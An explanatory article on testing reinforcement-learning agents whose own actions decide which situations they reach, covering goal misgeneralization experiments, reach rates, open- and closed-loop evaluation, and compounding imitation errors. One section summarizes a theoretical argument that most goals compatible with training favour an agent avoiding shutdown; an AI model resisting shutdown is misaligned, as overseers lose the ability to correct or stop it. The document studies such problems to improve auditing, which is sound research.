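# Testing Agents Whose Own Actions Decide Which Situations They Meet

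## How an agent's actions decide which situations it meets

In machine learning, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, where each action changes what the system faces next. Examples include game-playing programs, driving software and language models that operate a computer. A tester may want to learn which goal an agent pursues as well as how skilfully it performs, because two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. The tester can build a situation in which the two goals call for different actions and see which action the agent takes, but the agent's earlier actions determine whether it ever reaches that situation.

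### The classifier's fixed test

An image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a label, does not pose this difficulty. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. The two nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so accuracy on those photographs cannot show which one a network uses. The researchers therefore used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each combining one object's shape with another's texture. One shows a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50, a standard image network, labelled an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. Such a test case, in which two cues that agreed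 in training call for different responses, is called a cue conflict.

These images are still the usual tool for comparing how much networks rely on shape and texture, but they have flaws. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that traces of shape survive in what should be pure texture, that one cue often overpowers the other, and that people frequently can't recognize either. The headline ratio also ignores overall accuracy, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right earns the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. The 22.1% therefore deserves some caution. These problems concern how the images are made and scored, and the remedy was a better set of 6,000 images. ResNet-50 doesn't have to do anything to reach the elephant-skinned cat, because the examiner loads the file and the network returns a label. Every other network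 gets the same file, which makes the collection a fixed test set, meaning a list of cases chosen in advance and identical for every system.

Researchers have also run cue-conflict tests on agents, where the agent's route can affect which object it reaches first. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of cases, following colour over shape. That figure leaves out runs in which the agent had to pass through the red line to get to the gem, since the maze layout determined which object it reached first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger version, with 276 pairs of coloured shapes and 100 mazes for each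 pair. They recorded how often an agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The image test has no equivalent of that last outcome, because a classifier always gives a label.

### A level with two doors

The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. A *state* is an agent's situation at one step, including any history or memory its next action depends on. For a language model in the middle of a conversation, the state is the conversation so far. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and is usually a trained network. The *environment* is everything that turns a state and an action into the next state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

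In a small invented video-game level, the agent starts at a junction with two doors. The door with an exit sign over it opens onto a short corridor that bends round to an exit and contains no coin. The other door is unmarked and leads to a room with a coin at the left end and a second exit at the right end. The agent sees only the space it is standing in and must move at every step. Each door locks behind it, and walking into an exit ends the run.

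In every level the agent trained on, the coin lay at the exit, much as in Langosco and colleagues' version of the video game CoinRun. An agent that had learned to seek coins would therefore have the same training record as one that had learned to seek exits. In the room, the first would go left, toward the coin, and the second would go right, toward the exit. The room is the *conflict state*, where the two candidate goals lead to different actions.

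The junction is not a conflict state, because an agent that seeks exits and an agent that seeks coins both follow the sign there. The coin-seeking agent follows it because, in all its experience, coins lay at exits. Both agents take the corridor and leave the level, so the examiner cannot tell which is which. If the agents had a map of the whole level, the examiner could tell them apart at the junction, since the coin-seeking agent would always take the unmarked door and the exit-seeking agent would have no reason to prefer it.

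This is also why it is not enough to ask whether a level separates two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this question in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for an intended goal and a proxy, a substitute goal that fits the training equally well. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal. With "coin" as the intended goal and "exit" as the proxy, the two-door level qualifies because a policy that takes the corridor gets out as quickly as any other but collects no coin. But the definition compares policies that can take the whole level into account, and the two agents just described would behave alike throughout the level.

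Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, worked with single states instead. Their network had learned to find cheese that always lay in the top-right part of a maze. In about 5,000 new mazes, they studied the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner divide, which they call the decision square. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a simple statistical model given three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The network's choice thus depended partly on where the decision square lay, so a result from one such square may not hold at another.

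### The state distribution

How often an agent stands in the room depends on its *state distribution*, which one can build up a step at a time. Write $d_t(s)$ for the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. At step 1 this is just the start distribution, and, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, it is the same for every policy. In the two-door level, $d_1(\text{junction}) = 1$. From then on

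$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The three factors are the chance that the agent is in state $s$, the chance that it picks action $a$ there, and the chance that the environment then moves it to $s'$. The sum collects every way of arriving at $s'$. The average over a run of $T$ steps is

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t(s),$$

which is the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) use in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

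Suppose an agent takes the corridor with probability 0.9 and the unmarked door with probability 0.1, and once in the room goes for the coin with probability 0.7. Each move counts as one step. Then $d_2(\text{corridor}) = 0.9$ and $d_2(\text{room}) = 0.1$. At step 3 the agent is at the first exit with probability 0.9, at the coin with probability 0.07 and at the second exit with probability 0.03. Averaged over the three steps, $d^{\pi}(\text{room})$ is 0.1/3, or about 0.033, so the agent enters the room in a tenth of its runs and spends a thirtieth of its steps there. If another agent in the same level prefers unmarked doors and takes the corridor with probability only 0.2, its $d_2(\text{room})$ is 0.8.

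The reason is that π appears in the formula. An examiner who builds the level chooses the start distribution and the transition probabilities $P$, but π is the policy being tested, so replacing the agent or training it for another week changes the test. A classifier's test set does not depend on the classifier in this way. Ross and colleagues note that the dependence on π breaks the assumption behind most statistical learning theory, that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They add that when the environment is complex and its rules are unknown, an examiner cannot calculate $d^{\pi}$ beforehand and can only sample it by running the policy.

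An examiner also cannot freely choose the proportion of visits to each state by using a different agent. In the two-door level, no policy can spend more than a third of its three steps in the room, because step 1 is always at the junction and step 3 is always beyond the room. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use a general form of this limit. They weight later steps less than earlier ones, and require that the visits to each state balance the arrivals there from the start and from other states. The patterns of visits that meet this condition are exactly those that some policy can produce. The paper is about estimating how well an agent performs, with driving as one example, but the limit also matters for auditing an agent's goals. An agent reaches the conditions it operates in by following trajectories, so an auditor has to ask whether a test situation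 is reachable.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language-model agents on the same set of tasks, such as rebooking a train or processing a return. In one condition, an agent receives an ambiguous status the first time it calls a particular operation that changes the system's records. This tests whether the agent checks what actually happened. An agent that never calls the operation never receives the ambiguous status. The design allowed for 360 of these episodes, and the agents triggered the ambiguous status in 310. In 235 of those 310, the agent made neither a successful check nor a successful retry. Because the agents' own actions partly determined which episodes were among the 310, the fifteen agents may not have faced the same ambiguous statuses, even though they all received the same tasks.

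### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how an agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are those that the agent encounters with probability above a small threshold α when it begins from the normal start. *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would encounter with probability above α but this agent's policy does not. *Unreachable* states are valid states of the environment that no policy can reach from the normal start. In their example, the agent must move right across a grid at every step, so a corner above and behind the start is unreachable, although an agent placed there could still walk to the goal.

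In the two-door level, the junction is on-policy for every agent. If α is 0.01, say, the room is on-policy for an agent that tries the unmarked door one time in ten and off-policy for an agent that always follows the sign. The label therefore depends on both the state and the agent, and further training can change it. Standing in the corridor with the coin is an unreachable state because the coin is in the room, the doors lock, and no sequence of moves leads from the room to the corridor. An examiner could still set the simulator to that state directly, but the agent's behaviour there may not be very informative. When Witty and colleagues put game-playing agents into off-policy and unreachable states, even slight departures from familiar states led to poor decisions.

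### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

The same distinction separates two ways of scoring an agent, whose names are most common in research on self-driving cars. In *open-loop evaluation*, the examiner scores the agent's actions on recorded states. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these actions "do not affect future states". In *closed-loop evaluation*, the agent acts, the environment responds, and the examiner scores the resulting trajectory. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the difference in terms of distributions: an open-loop test scores a policy on the states an expert visited, and a closed-loop test scores it on the states it brings about itself. In the notation above, the open-loop test averages over $d^{\pi_E}$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and the closed-loop test averages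 over $d^{\pi}$.

Suppose a human player has recorded a run of the two-door level, going through the unmarked door and then left to the coin. In an open-loop test, the examiner shows the agent the recorded junction and asks for a move. If the agent picks the corridor, the examiner notes a disagreement but still shows it the next recorded state, which is the room. Every agent therefore gives an answer in the room, including agents that would never have gone in. This gives the examiner a fixed test set again, but it means asking about a situation that the agent did not bring about. Scoring also needs care because, as Guan and colleagues point out, open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives. Here, an agent that turns right in the room would be marked wrong merely because the player turned left, even though the examiner wanted to learn which way the agent would turn.

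In a closed-loop test, the agent that picks the corridor follows it out of the level. The examiner gets an accurate record of what the agent does when left alone, but never observes it in the room.

Some tests are closed-loop for the agent's own position and open-loop for everything else that moves. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, the tested car moves freely and receives simulated views from its current position, while the other vehicles replay recorded journeys and do not react to it. The equivalent in the two-door level would be a guard who paces the room along a recorded path and keeps walking even if the agent is standing in his way.

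## Why a planned conflict may never be reached, or be reached too late

An examiner can build the two-door level as planned and still not learn whether an agent seeks coins or exits. The agent may never enter the room, or may enter it only on unusual runs, which may not resemble the rest. It may also arrive with so little time left, or after so many mistakes, that turning right no longer shows a preference for exits. Extra runs help when visits are rare, but they don't correct a biased sample or a late arrival.

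### What the missing runs could hide

The *reach rate*, written ρ, is the share of runs in which an agent arrives at the conflict state by its own actions. Write $q$ for the choice rate, the share of those arrivals in which the agent then goes for the coin. An examiner can count both. Usually, though, the examiner wants a different number, $p$, which is the rate at which the agent would go for the coin if somebody put it in the room on every run:

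$$p = \rho q + (1-\rho)u.$$

Here $u$ is the rate at which the agent would have gone for the coin on the runs that never got to the room. Nobody has seen any of those choices, so $u$ could be anything from 0 to 1, and all that follows is

$$\rho q \;\le\; p \;\le\; \rho q + 1 - \rho.$$

With ρ = 0.2 and $q$ = 0.9, the limits are 0.18 and 0.98. An agent that took the coin on nine visits out of ten might therefore take it less than a fifth of the time overall, or nearly always, and the test can't rule out either. The limits are 1 − ρ apart, whatever the agent did in the room.

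This is sometimes too pessimistic. If the agent has no memory and every run uses the same level, the room is a single state, the policy gives the same probabilities there each time, and $p$ equals $q$. The two can differ when runs vary in something that affects both the choice of door and the choice in the room. Suppose the agent remembers what it has seen, and the exit sign is lit on 80% of runs and dark on the others. The agent always follows a lit sign and always takes the unmarked door when the sign is dark. Every visit to the room then comes from a run with a dark sign, and on those visits the agent goes for the coin 90% of the time. If it entered the room after seeing a lit sign, it might always head for the second exit, which would put $p$ at 0.18, or always for the coin, which would put $p$ at 0.98. The test records would be identical in both cases. The examiner could assume that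 the sign makes no difference once the agent is in the room, and report 0.9. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the examiner can't check it from these runs.

The limits also depend on the assumption that placing the agent directly in the conflict doesn't change its choice in runs where it would have reached the conflict anyway.

An overall score makes the problem even harder to see, because the share of all runs that end with the coin is ρ$q$, which combines how often the agent reaches the room with how often it chooses the coin there. If one agent enters the room on 10% of runs and another on 80%, and both take the coin on 70% of their visits, their scores are 0.07 and 0.56. Someone who saw only the scores would think the second agent far more attracted to coins, although the two behave identically in the room. An agent that enters on 80% of runs and takes the coin on 8.75% of its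 visits also scores 0.07, so it would seem as attracted to coins as the first agent, even though it nearly always leaves the coin behind. Reporting ρ and $q$ separately avoids both mistakes and requires no extra runs.

### How many runs it takes

If each run reaches the planned conflict with probability ρ, an examiner needs about 100/ρ runs to collect 100 arrivals, which is 1,000 runs at ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 at ρ = 0.01. A sample of 100 arrivals is not excessive. If the true choice rate is 0.9, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.84 to 0.96. Ten thousand runs take little compute in a small maze but a great deal for a language-model agent that spends hours on each task.

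If no run reaches the room, the examiner learns something about ρ but nothing about $q$. The chance of this happening in $n$ independent runs is $(1-\rho)^n$. With 300 runs, that chance is 5% when ρ is 0.00994, so the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the reach rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately $3/n$. However, 300 empty runs don't rule out a reach rate of 0.5%, and at that rate an agent that runs a million times after release would enter the room about 5,000 times.

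More runs don't narrow the gap between the limits on $p$ either. With ρ = 0.01 and $q$ = 0.9, the limits are 0.009 and 0.999. Ten million runs would give very precise estimates of ρ and $q$ but would not change these limits.

### Arriving with a history

Now suppose that the level has a clock, and a hallway before the junction where an agent can lose time. The room is longer, with the coin five steps to the left of the door and the second exit two steps to the right. An agent that enters with ten steps remaining can reach either, but one that enters with three can reach only the exit. If that agent seeks coins, it can't reach the coin and may as well go right, and the examiner will record that it chose the exit. A state includes whatever the next action depends on, so the room with three steps remaining is a different state from the room with ten, and it isn't a conflict state.

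An agent may also reach a planned conflict after spending the resource it needs to make the choice. In Keys and Chests, a maze game adapted by Langosco and colleagues, opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that passes a chest without a key has not declined to open it. Their agent was trained where chests outnumbered keys two to one. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory display and left chests unopened. A count of opened chests would not separate that confusion from the agent's preference for keys.

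Mistakes tend to grow along a trajectory, so runs that reach the planned conflict late are often ones in which something has already gone wrong. These late runs can therefore also be a biased sample.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to a random accessible spot. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

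Measuring this takes care, because touching the coin ends the run wherever the agent was heading, and an agent that ignores coins will still hit some of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that baseline, so seeing the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no influence. Its ten trained agents, each tested on 1,000 episodes, earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

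An agent can get a surprisingly high score by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50%, so getting it in more than half the levels is not enough to show that an agent seeks coins. The 3.63-point difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. An agent they retrained to pursue the coin, using a proprietary method, got it in 71.70% of levels. This suggests that the useful part of the scale runs from about 55% to 72%. The invisible coin makes a better baseline than the crude policy because it stops the agent from seeing the coin without changing its skill.

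Deaths need separate treatment, because a run that ends in lava before the agent gets near the coin is not evidence of whether the agent pursues coins. Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, so a death on a test level didn't count as one. They did record how often agents died or got stuck, but on the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end. That shows the agents could play the game, but not how many test runs ended too early, which an examiner would need to know to calculate the reach rate.

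Deaths and delays can also depend on the agent's goal. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, monsters stand close to the coin. The standard agent stayed stuck on the left, while the retrained agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could get near. If an examiner had kept only the runs in which an agent got close to the coin, the standard agent's run would have been excluded for a reason connected to the goal being tested.

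Another CoinRun experiment put the conflict at the far end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. If those were independent trials, the agent goes through on more than 97% of arrivals, with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence about runs in which the agent survives that far. There is no obvious reason why the other runs would differ, but the 114 successes can't rule out a difference.

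### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in their monster gridworld by letting it run for longer than in training, without having to rearrange anything. The board is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and a monster that catches an unshielded agent costs 1 point. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no points, so the agent should collect them while there are monsters and go for apples once the monsters are gone. The rules "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to much the same behaviour until the agent brings them into conflict by destroying the last monster.

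Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length they trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had seldom met a board without them. In the tests, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. The likely explanation is that the 25-step agents had too little experience without monsters. They did have information about the rewards, since even in 25 steps they ate some apples and earned points for them, and they never earned a point for a shield.

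A closed-loop test of 25 steps would have missed this because it would have ended before the two goals conflicted. A longer test can also miss it if the agent is too clumsy to destroy the monsters, because collecting shields is then the right thing to do throughout. An agent that destroys all the monsters by step 50 has 150 steps left to collect useless shields, while one that takes until step 150 has only 50. Two agents with the same preference can therefore finish with different totals, so it would be fairer to start counting when the last monster disappears.

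In another gridworld by Shah and colleagues, the conflict comes too late to be much use as a warning. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, and new trees appear more slowly when few are left. It learns as it acts, and nobody resets the board. At first it chops so badly that chopping more would serve either goal, chopping as fast as possible or chopping sustainably. By the time the two goals require different behavior, the agent is good enough to clear most boards completely. It then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns restraint, and in a version where trees cannot grow back from nothing, it never recovers. An examiner who waited for this conflict to arise naturally would learn the agent's goal only after the trees were gone.

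Shah and colleagues also measured how readily the agent chopped trees at each stage of training by starting it on boards with one to ten randomly placed trees. They point out that these boards differ from the ones the agent produces itself. The agent tends to chop nearby trees first, so the trees left in a natural run are usually farther away and can take more work to harvest than the same number placed at random.

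### Separating a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that fails to collect what it should may have the wrong goal or may just be bad at the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to tell these apart with two kinds of level. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the proxy goal can mean falling short on the intended one. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to go to the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing.

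Abdel Sadek and colleagues labelled levels by checking whether the cheese was in the corner, which is only approximately right. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels with randomly placed cheese, and those levels can't separate the goals because no policy can get the cheese. Even a perfect agent would therefore miss some of the reward, so they used the scores of agents trained entirely on levels from the distinguishing set as a practical ceiling.

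The test used three scores: cheese collected in distinguishing levels, cheese collected in non-distinguishing levels, and visits to the corner in distinguishing levels. An agent that scores low on the first and high on the other two can play the game but goes to the corner instead of the cheese. Agents trained on an ordinary random mix of levels showed this pattern until about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing. In a similar game with a dish in place of the corner, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Another training method, which favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, prevented the problem in the corner game with 1% distinguishing levels.

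The check on skill proved useful in their version of Keys and Chests, because agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on the non-distinguishing levels, which have few keys and many chests. The agents had never seen such levels in training, so a low score there can come from unfamiliarity alone.

But these three scores would misclassify the coin-seeking agent in the two-door level, where it and the exit-seeking agent both take the corridor. Both agents do well on ordinary levels and reach the exit without the coin in this one, so the scores would class both as competent agents with the wrong goal. The coin-seeking agent would have gone for the coin if it had known where it was. The mazes avoid this problem because the mouse sees the whole level from the start.

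### The goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, describe precisely how little an agent's behaviour in training reveals about its goal. They treat a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state, and divide the states into those visited in training and those not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available. For an agent trained on CoinRun, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level, because the coin was at the end of the level in every visited state.

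Any prediction about unvisited states therefore needs a further assumption about which goal in the set the agent has learned. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one at random, and consider an agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down. Suppose the other actions can lead to $n$ different states to which the agent can keep returning. Take any goal that favours shutdown, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of those $n$ states. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the new goal favours staying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. Each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if $n$ is 9. The argument also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return to any training state from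 the new situation.

The random draw is the weakest assumption, and one that Krakovna and Kramar would like to see relaxed. Real training favours some goals over others. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents were trained to reach an object of one shape and colour. When they met new objects, they tended to be guided more by shape than by colour, although the training reward fitted both.

The swapping argument also has a gap that matters for the two-door level. It assumes that changing the rewards of unvisited states never changes which action is best in a visited one. That holds in CoinRun, where the game places the coin before the run begins and no move leads from one kind of level to the other. It can fail when the agent could reach an unvisited state. If an agent passes the junction on every run and knows there is a coin behind the unmarked door, then always taking the corridor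 is inconsistent with valuing the coin well above the exit. The agent's behavior in states it visits is then evidence of how it values what is in a room it has never entered.

### Whether turning away counts as evidence

If an agent never enters the room, its choice of door may already show what it seeks. How much it shows depends on how likely each kind of agent was to take the corridor. Suppose the examiner starts out thinking that coin-seeking and exit-seeking are equally probable. If the agents have a map, a coin-seeking agent might take the corridor only 5% of the time, by mistake, and an exit-seeking agent 50% of the time, since either door leads to an exit. Seeing the agent take the corridor then raises the probability that it seeks exits from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Without a map, both kinds of agent follow the sign equally often, so the probability stays at 50%.

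So the turn is evidence about the agent's goal only in combination with what the agent believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), on the limits of predicting an agent's decisions in new situations from its past behaviour, calls a related problem "goal-environment ambiguity". It notes that knowing the agent's model of the world helps, because this shows which decisions are best from the agent's point of view. It also cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works. If an examiner has good evidence that the agent is robustly capable, wrong beliefs become a less likely explanation for the turn. But the agent could know how doors and corridors work and still be wrong about where the coin is in this particular level.

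Distance can explain the turn even if the agent knows everything. Suppose the coin takes ten more steps to reach than the corridor's exit, and the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. A coin worth twice as much as the exit is then worth $2 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.70, times as much, so an agent that values coins more highly still takes the corridor. The effect of distance varies greatly between experiments. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both used a discount of 0.1% per step, so ten extra steps reduce a reward by only about 1%. Brown and Young subtracted 0.1 points for every step that did not reach the goal and gave 1 point for reaching it, so ten extra steps cancelled the whole reward. A trained network may also be more sensitive to distance than its rewards would justify, and distances helped Mini and colleagues predict their maze network's choices.

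Incompetence can also explain where an agent ends up. If the coin-seeking agent in the example has a map but reads it so badly that it ends up in the corridor 45% of the time, seeing an agent there raises the probability of exit-seeking only from 50% to 53%. Shah and colleagues show that incompetence and pursuit of a different goal can look very different over a longer run. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and steadily lost points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent failed to visit the spheres in the right order in both tests, but only its behaviour with the bad partner suggests that it was pursuing a goal.

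Langosco and colleagues quantified this contrast by comparing how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a 20-by-20 grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths from a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and a single turn at a junction is hardly a long enough path for it. For language models, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a measure by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for what an agent is able to do on a task and differs measurably from plain performance.

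Many turns are better evidence than one. Brown and Young varied the maze for each pair of objects, so neither object always had the shorter route. Using three quarters of the pairs, they scored every object for each agent, then predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Aimless wandering would be unlikely to produce such a consistent ranking.

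An examiner who wants to use the agent's turn in the two-door level can change the level. A window in the unmarked door would let the agent see the coin, and making the two routes equally long would remove distance as a factor. A separate level with only the unmarked door would show whether the agent can get through it and pick up a coin. With these changes, the agent would face the choice between coin and exit at the junction, where every run begins, so the reach rate would be 1. But this would test a choice between two visible options, and an agent might choose differently after walking into the room and unexpectedly finding a coin.

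## How small errors compound along a trajectory

An agent that must reach a planned conflict can go wrong at any step, and one wrong step may take it into states that its training never covered. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, where an agent learns to act by copying an expert. Their theorems use the agent's rate of agreement with a reference on recorded states, which an examiner often has, to bound how badly the agent can do when it runs by itself.

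### Behaviour cloning and the quadratic bound

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. A developer records the states an expert meets while performing the task, along with the action the expert takes in each, and trains a network to predict the action from the state. The developer can then measure the error rate ε, the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from new expert runs. This is an open-loop test, so ε describes the network's behaviour on $d^{\pi_E}$, the expert's state distribution, and not on the states the network reaches once it is in control.

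Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this difference can cost. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step $t$ on the expert's states, so that ε is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. Until its first disagreement, the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done and is still in the expert's states. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, ε gives no information about the agent's behaviour, so assume the worst, an extra cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step. Then

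$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_E) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin. The proof requires bounded costs, a deterministic expert, and an ε that holds for new expert runs as well as the training data. The bound is so loose because the proof assumes nothing about how easily the agent can recover from a mistake in the environment.

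Take ε = 0.01 at every step and $T$ = 100. If the agent never recovers from a mistake, it loses step $t$ whenever it has slipped at or before $t$, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

Suppose three agents each agree with the expert on 99% of the expert's states but differ in how quickly they recover from a slip. In a run of 100 steps, the agent that recovers at once loses only the steps on which it slips, or 100 × 0.01 = 1 on average. An agent that loses five steps per slip loses a little under 5 in total. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles the first agent's loss to 2 steps, but roughly triples the loss of the agent that never recovers, to about 114.

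In the first case the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, which is uninformative because a 100-step run can't lose more than 100 steps. It is useful only when ε is well below $1/T$. At ε = 0.001 the bound is 10, and an agent that never recovers loses about 4.9 steps.

Errors can compound quadratically even when mistakes sometimes cancel. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct, but at test time it has to use its own previous output. With ε = 0.01, his formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items. Language models also continue from their own output, but this example doesn't show whether their errors compound in the same way.

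### DAgger and the cost of one wrong action

Cloning never shows the agent how to get back on course, because a good expert seldom leaves it. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data in the states the agent reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The developer runs that policy and records every state it visits, including the ones its mistakes lead to.
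3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, and finally keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

Early policies can be so bad that they visit mostly useless states, so the developer may let the expert choose some actions in the first rounds.

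The guarantee rests on a different error rate, the rate at which the agent and the expert disagree on the agent's own states. Call it $\varepsilon_\pi$. Imagine a series of hybrid runs in which the agent acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the two disagree at that step. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each move of the handover then adds at most μ times the probability of disagreement, and adding up all $T$ moves gives

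$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + \mu T \varepsilon_\pi.$$

The *recoverability* parameter is μ, which Ross and colleagues write as $u$. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, μ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action sends a robot off a cliff, μ can be close to $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $\mu T$ rounds of DAgger, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $\mu T\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the loss of the single policy that best fits the expert's labels across all the rounds. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex training loss that is never smaller than the disagreement rate. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed grows with $\mu^2T^2$. If no available policy can copy the expert in all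 the states collected, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large and the guarantee is weak.

A cloned policy's errors can still compound when μ is small, because μ describes what the expert could repair, and the clone may not have learned how. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a simple example: one state costs nothing, every other state costs 1 per step, and the expert can return to the zero-cost state in one move. Since the expert never leaves that state, its recordings never include the return move, and a cloned policy that slips may stay in the costly states for the rest of the run. Its cost can therefore still grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. If returning takes $k$ steps, DAgger's cost grows as $kT\varepsilon$. If returning is impossible, any method's cost can grow quadratically. The "repaired at once" figure of 1 lost step therefore applies only when the environment permits the repair and the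 agent knows how to make it.

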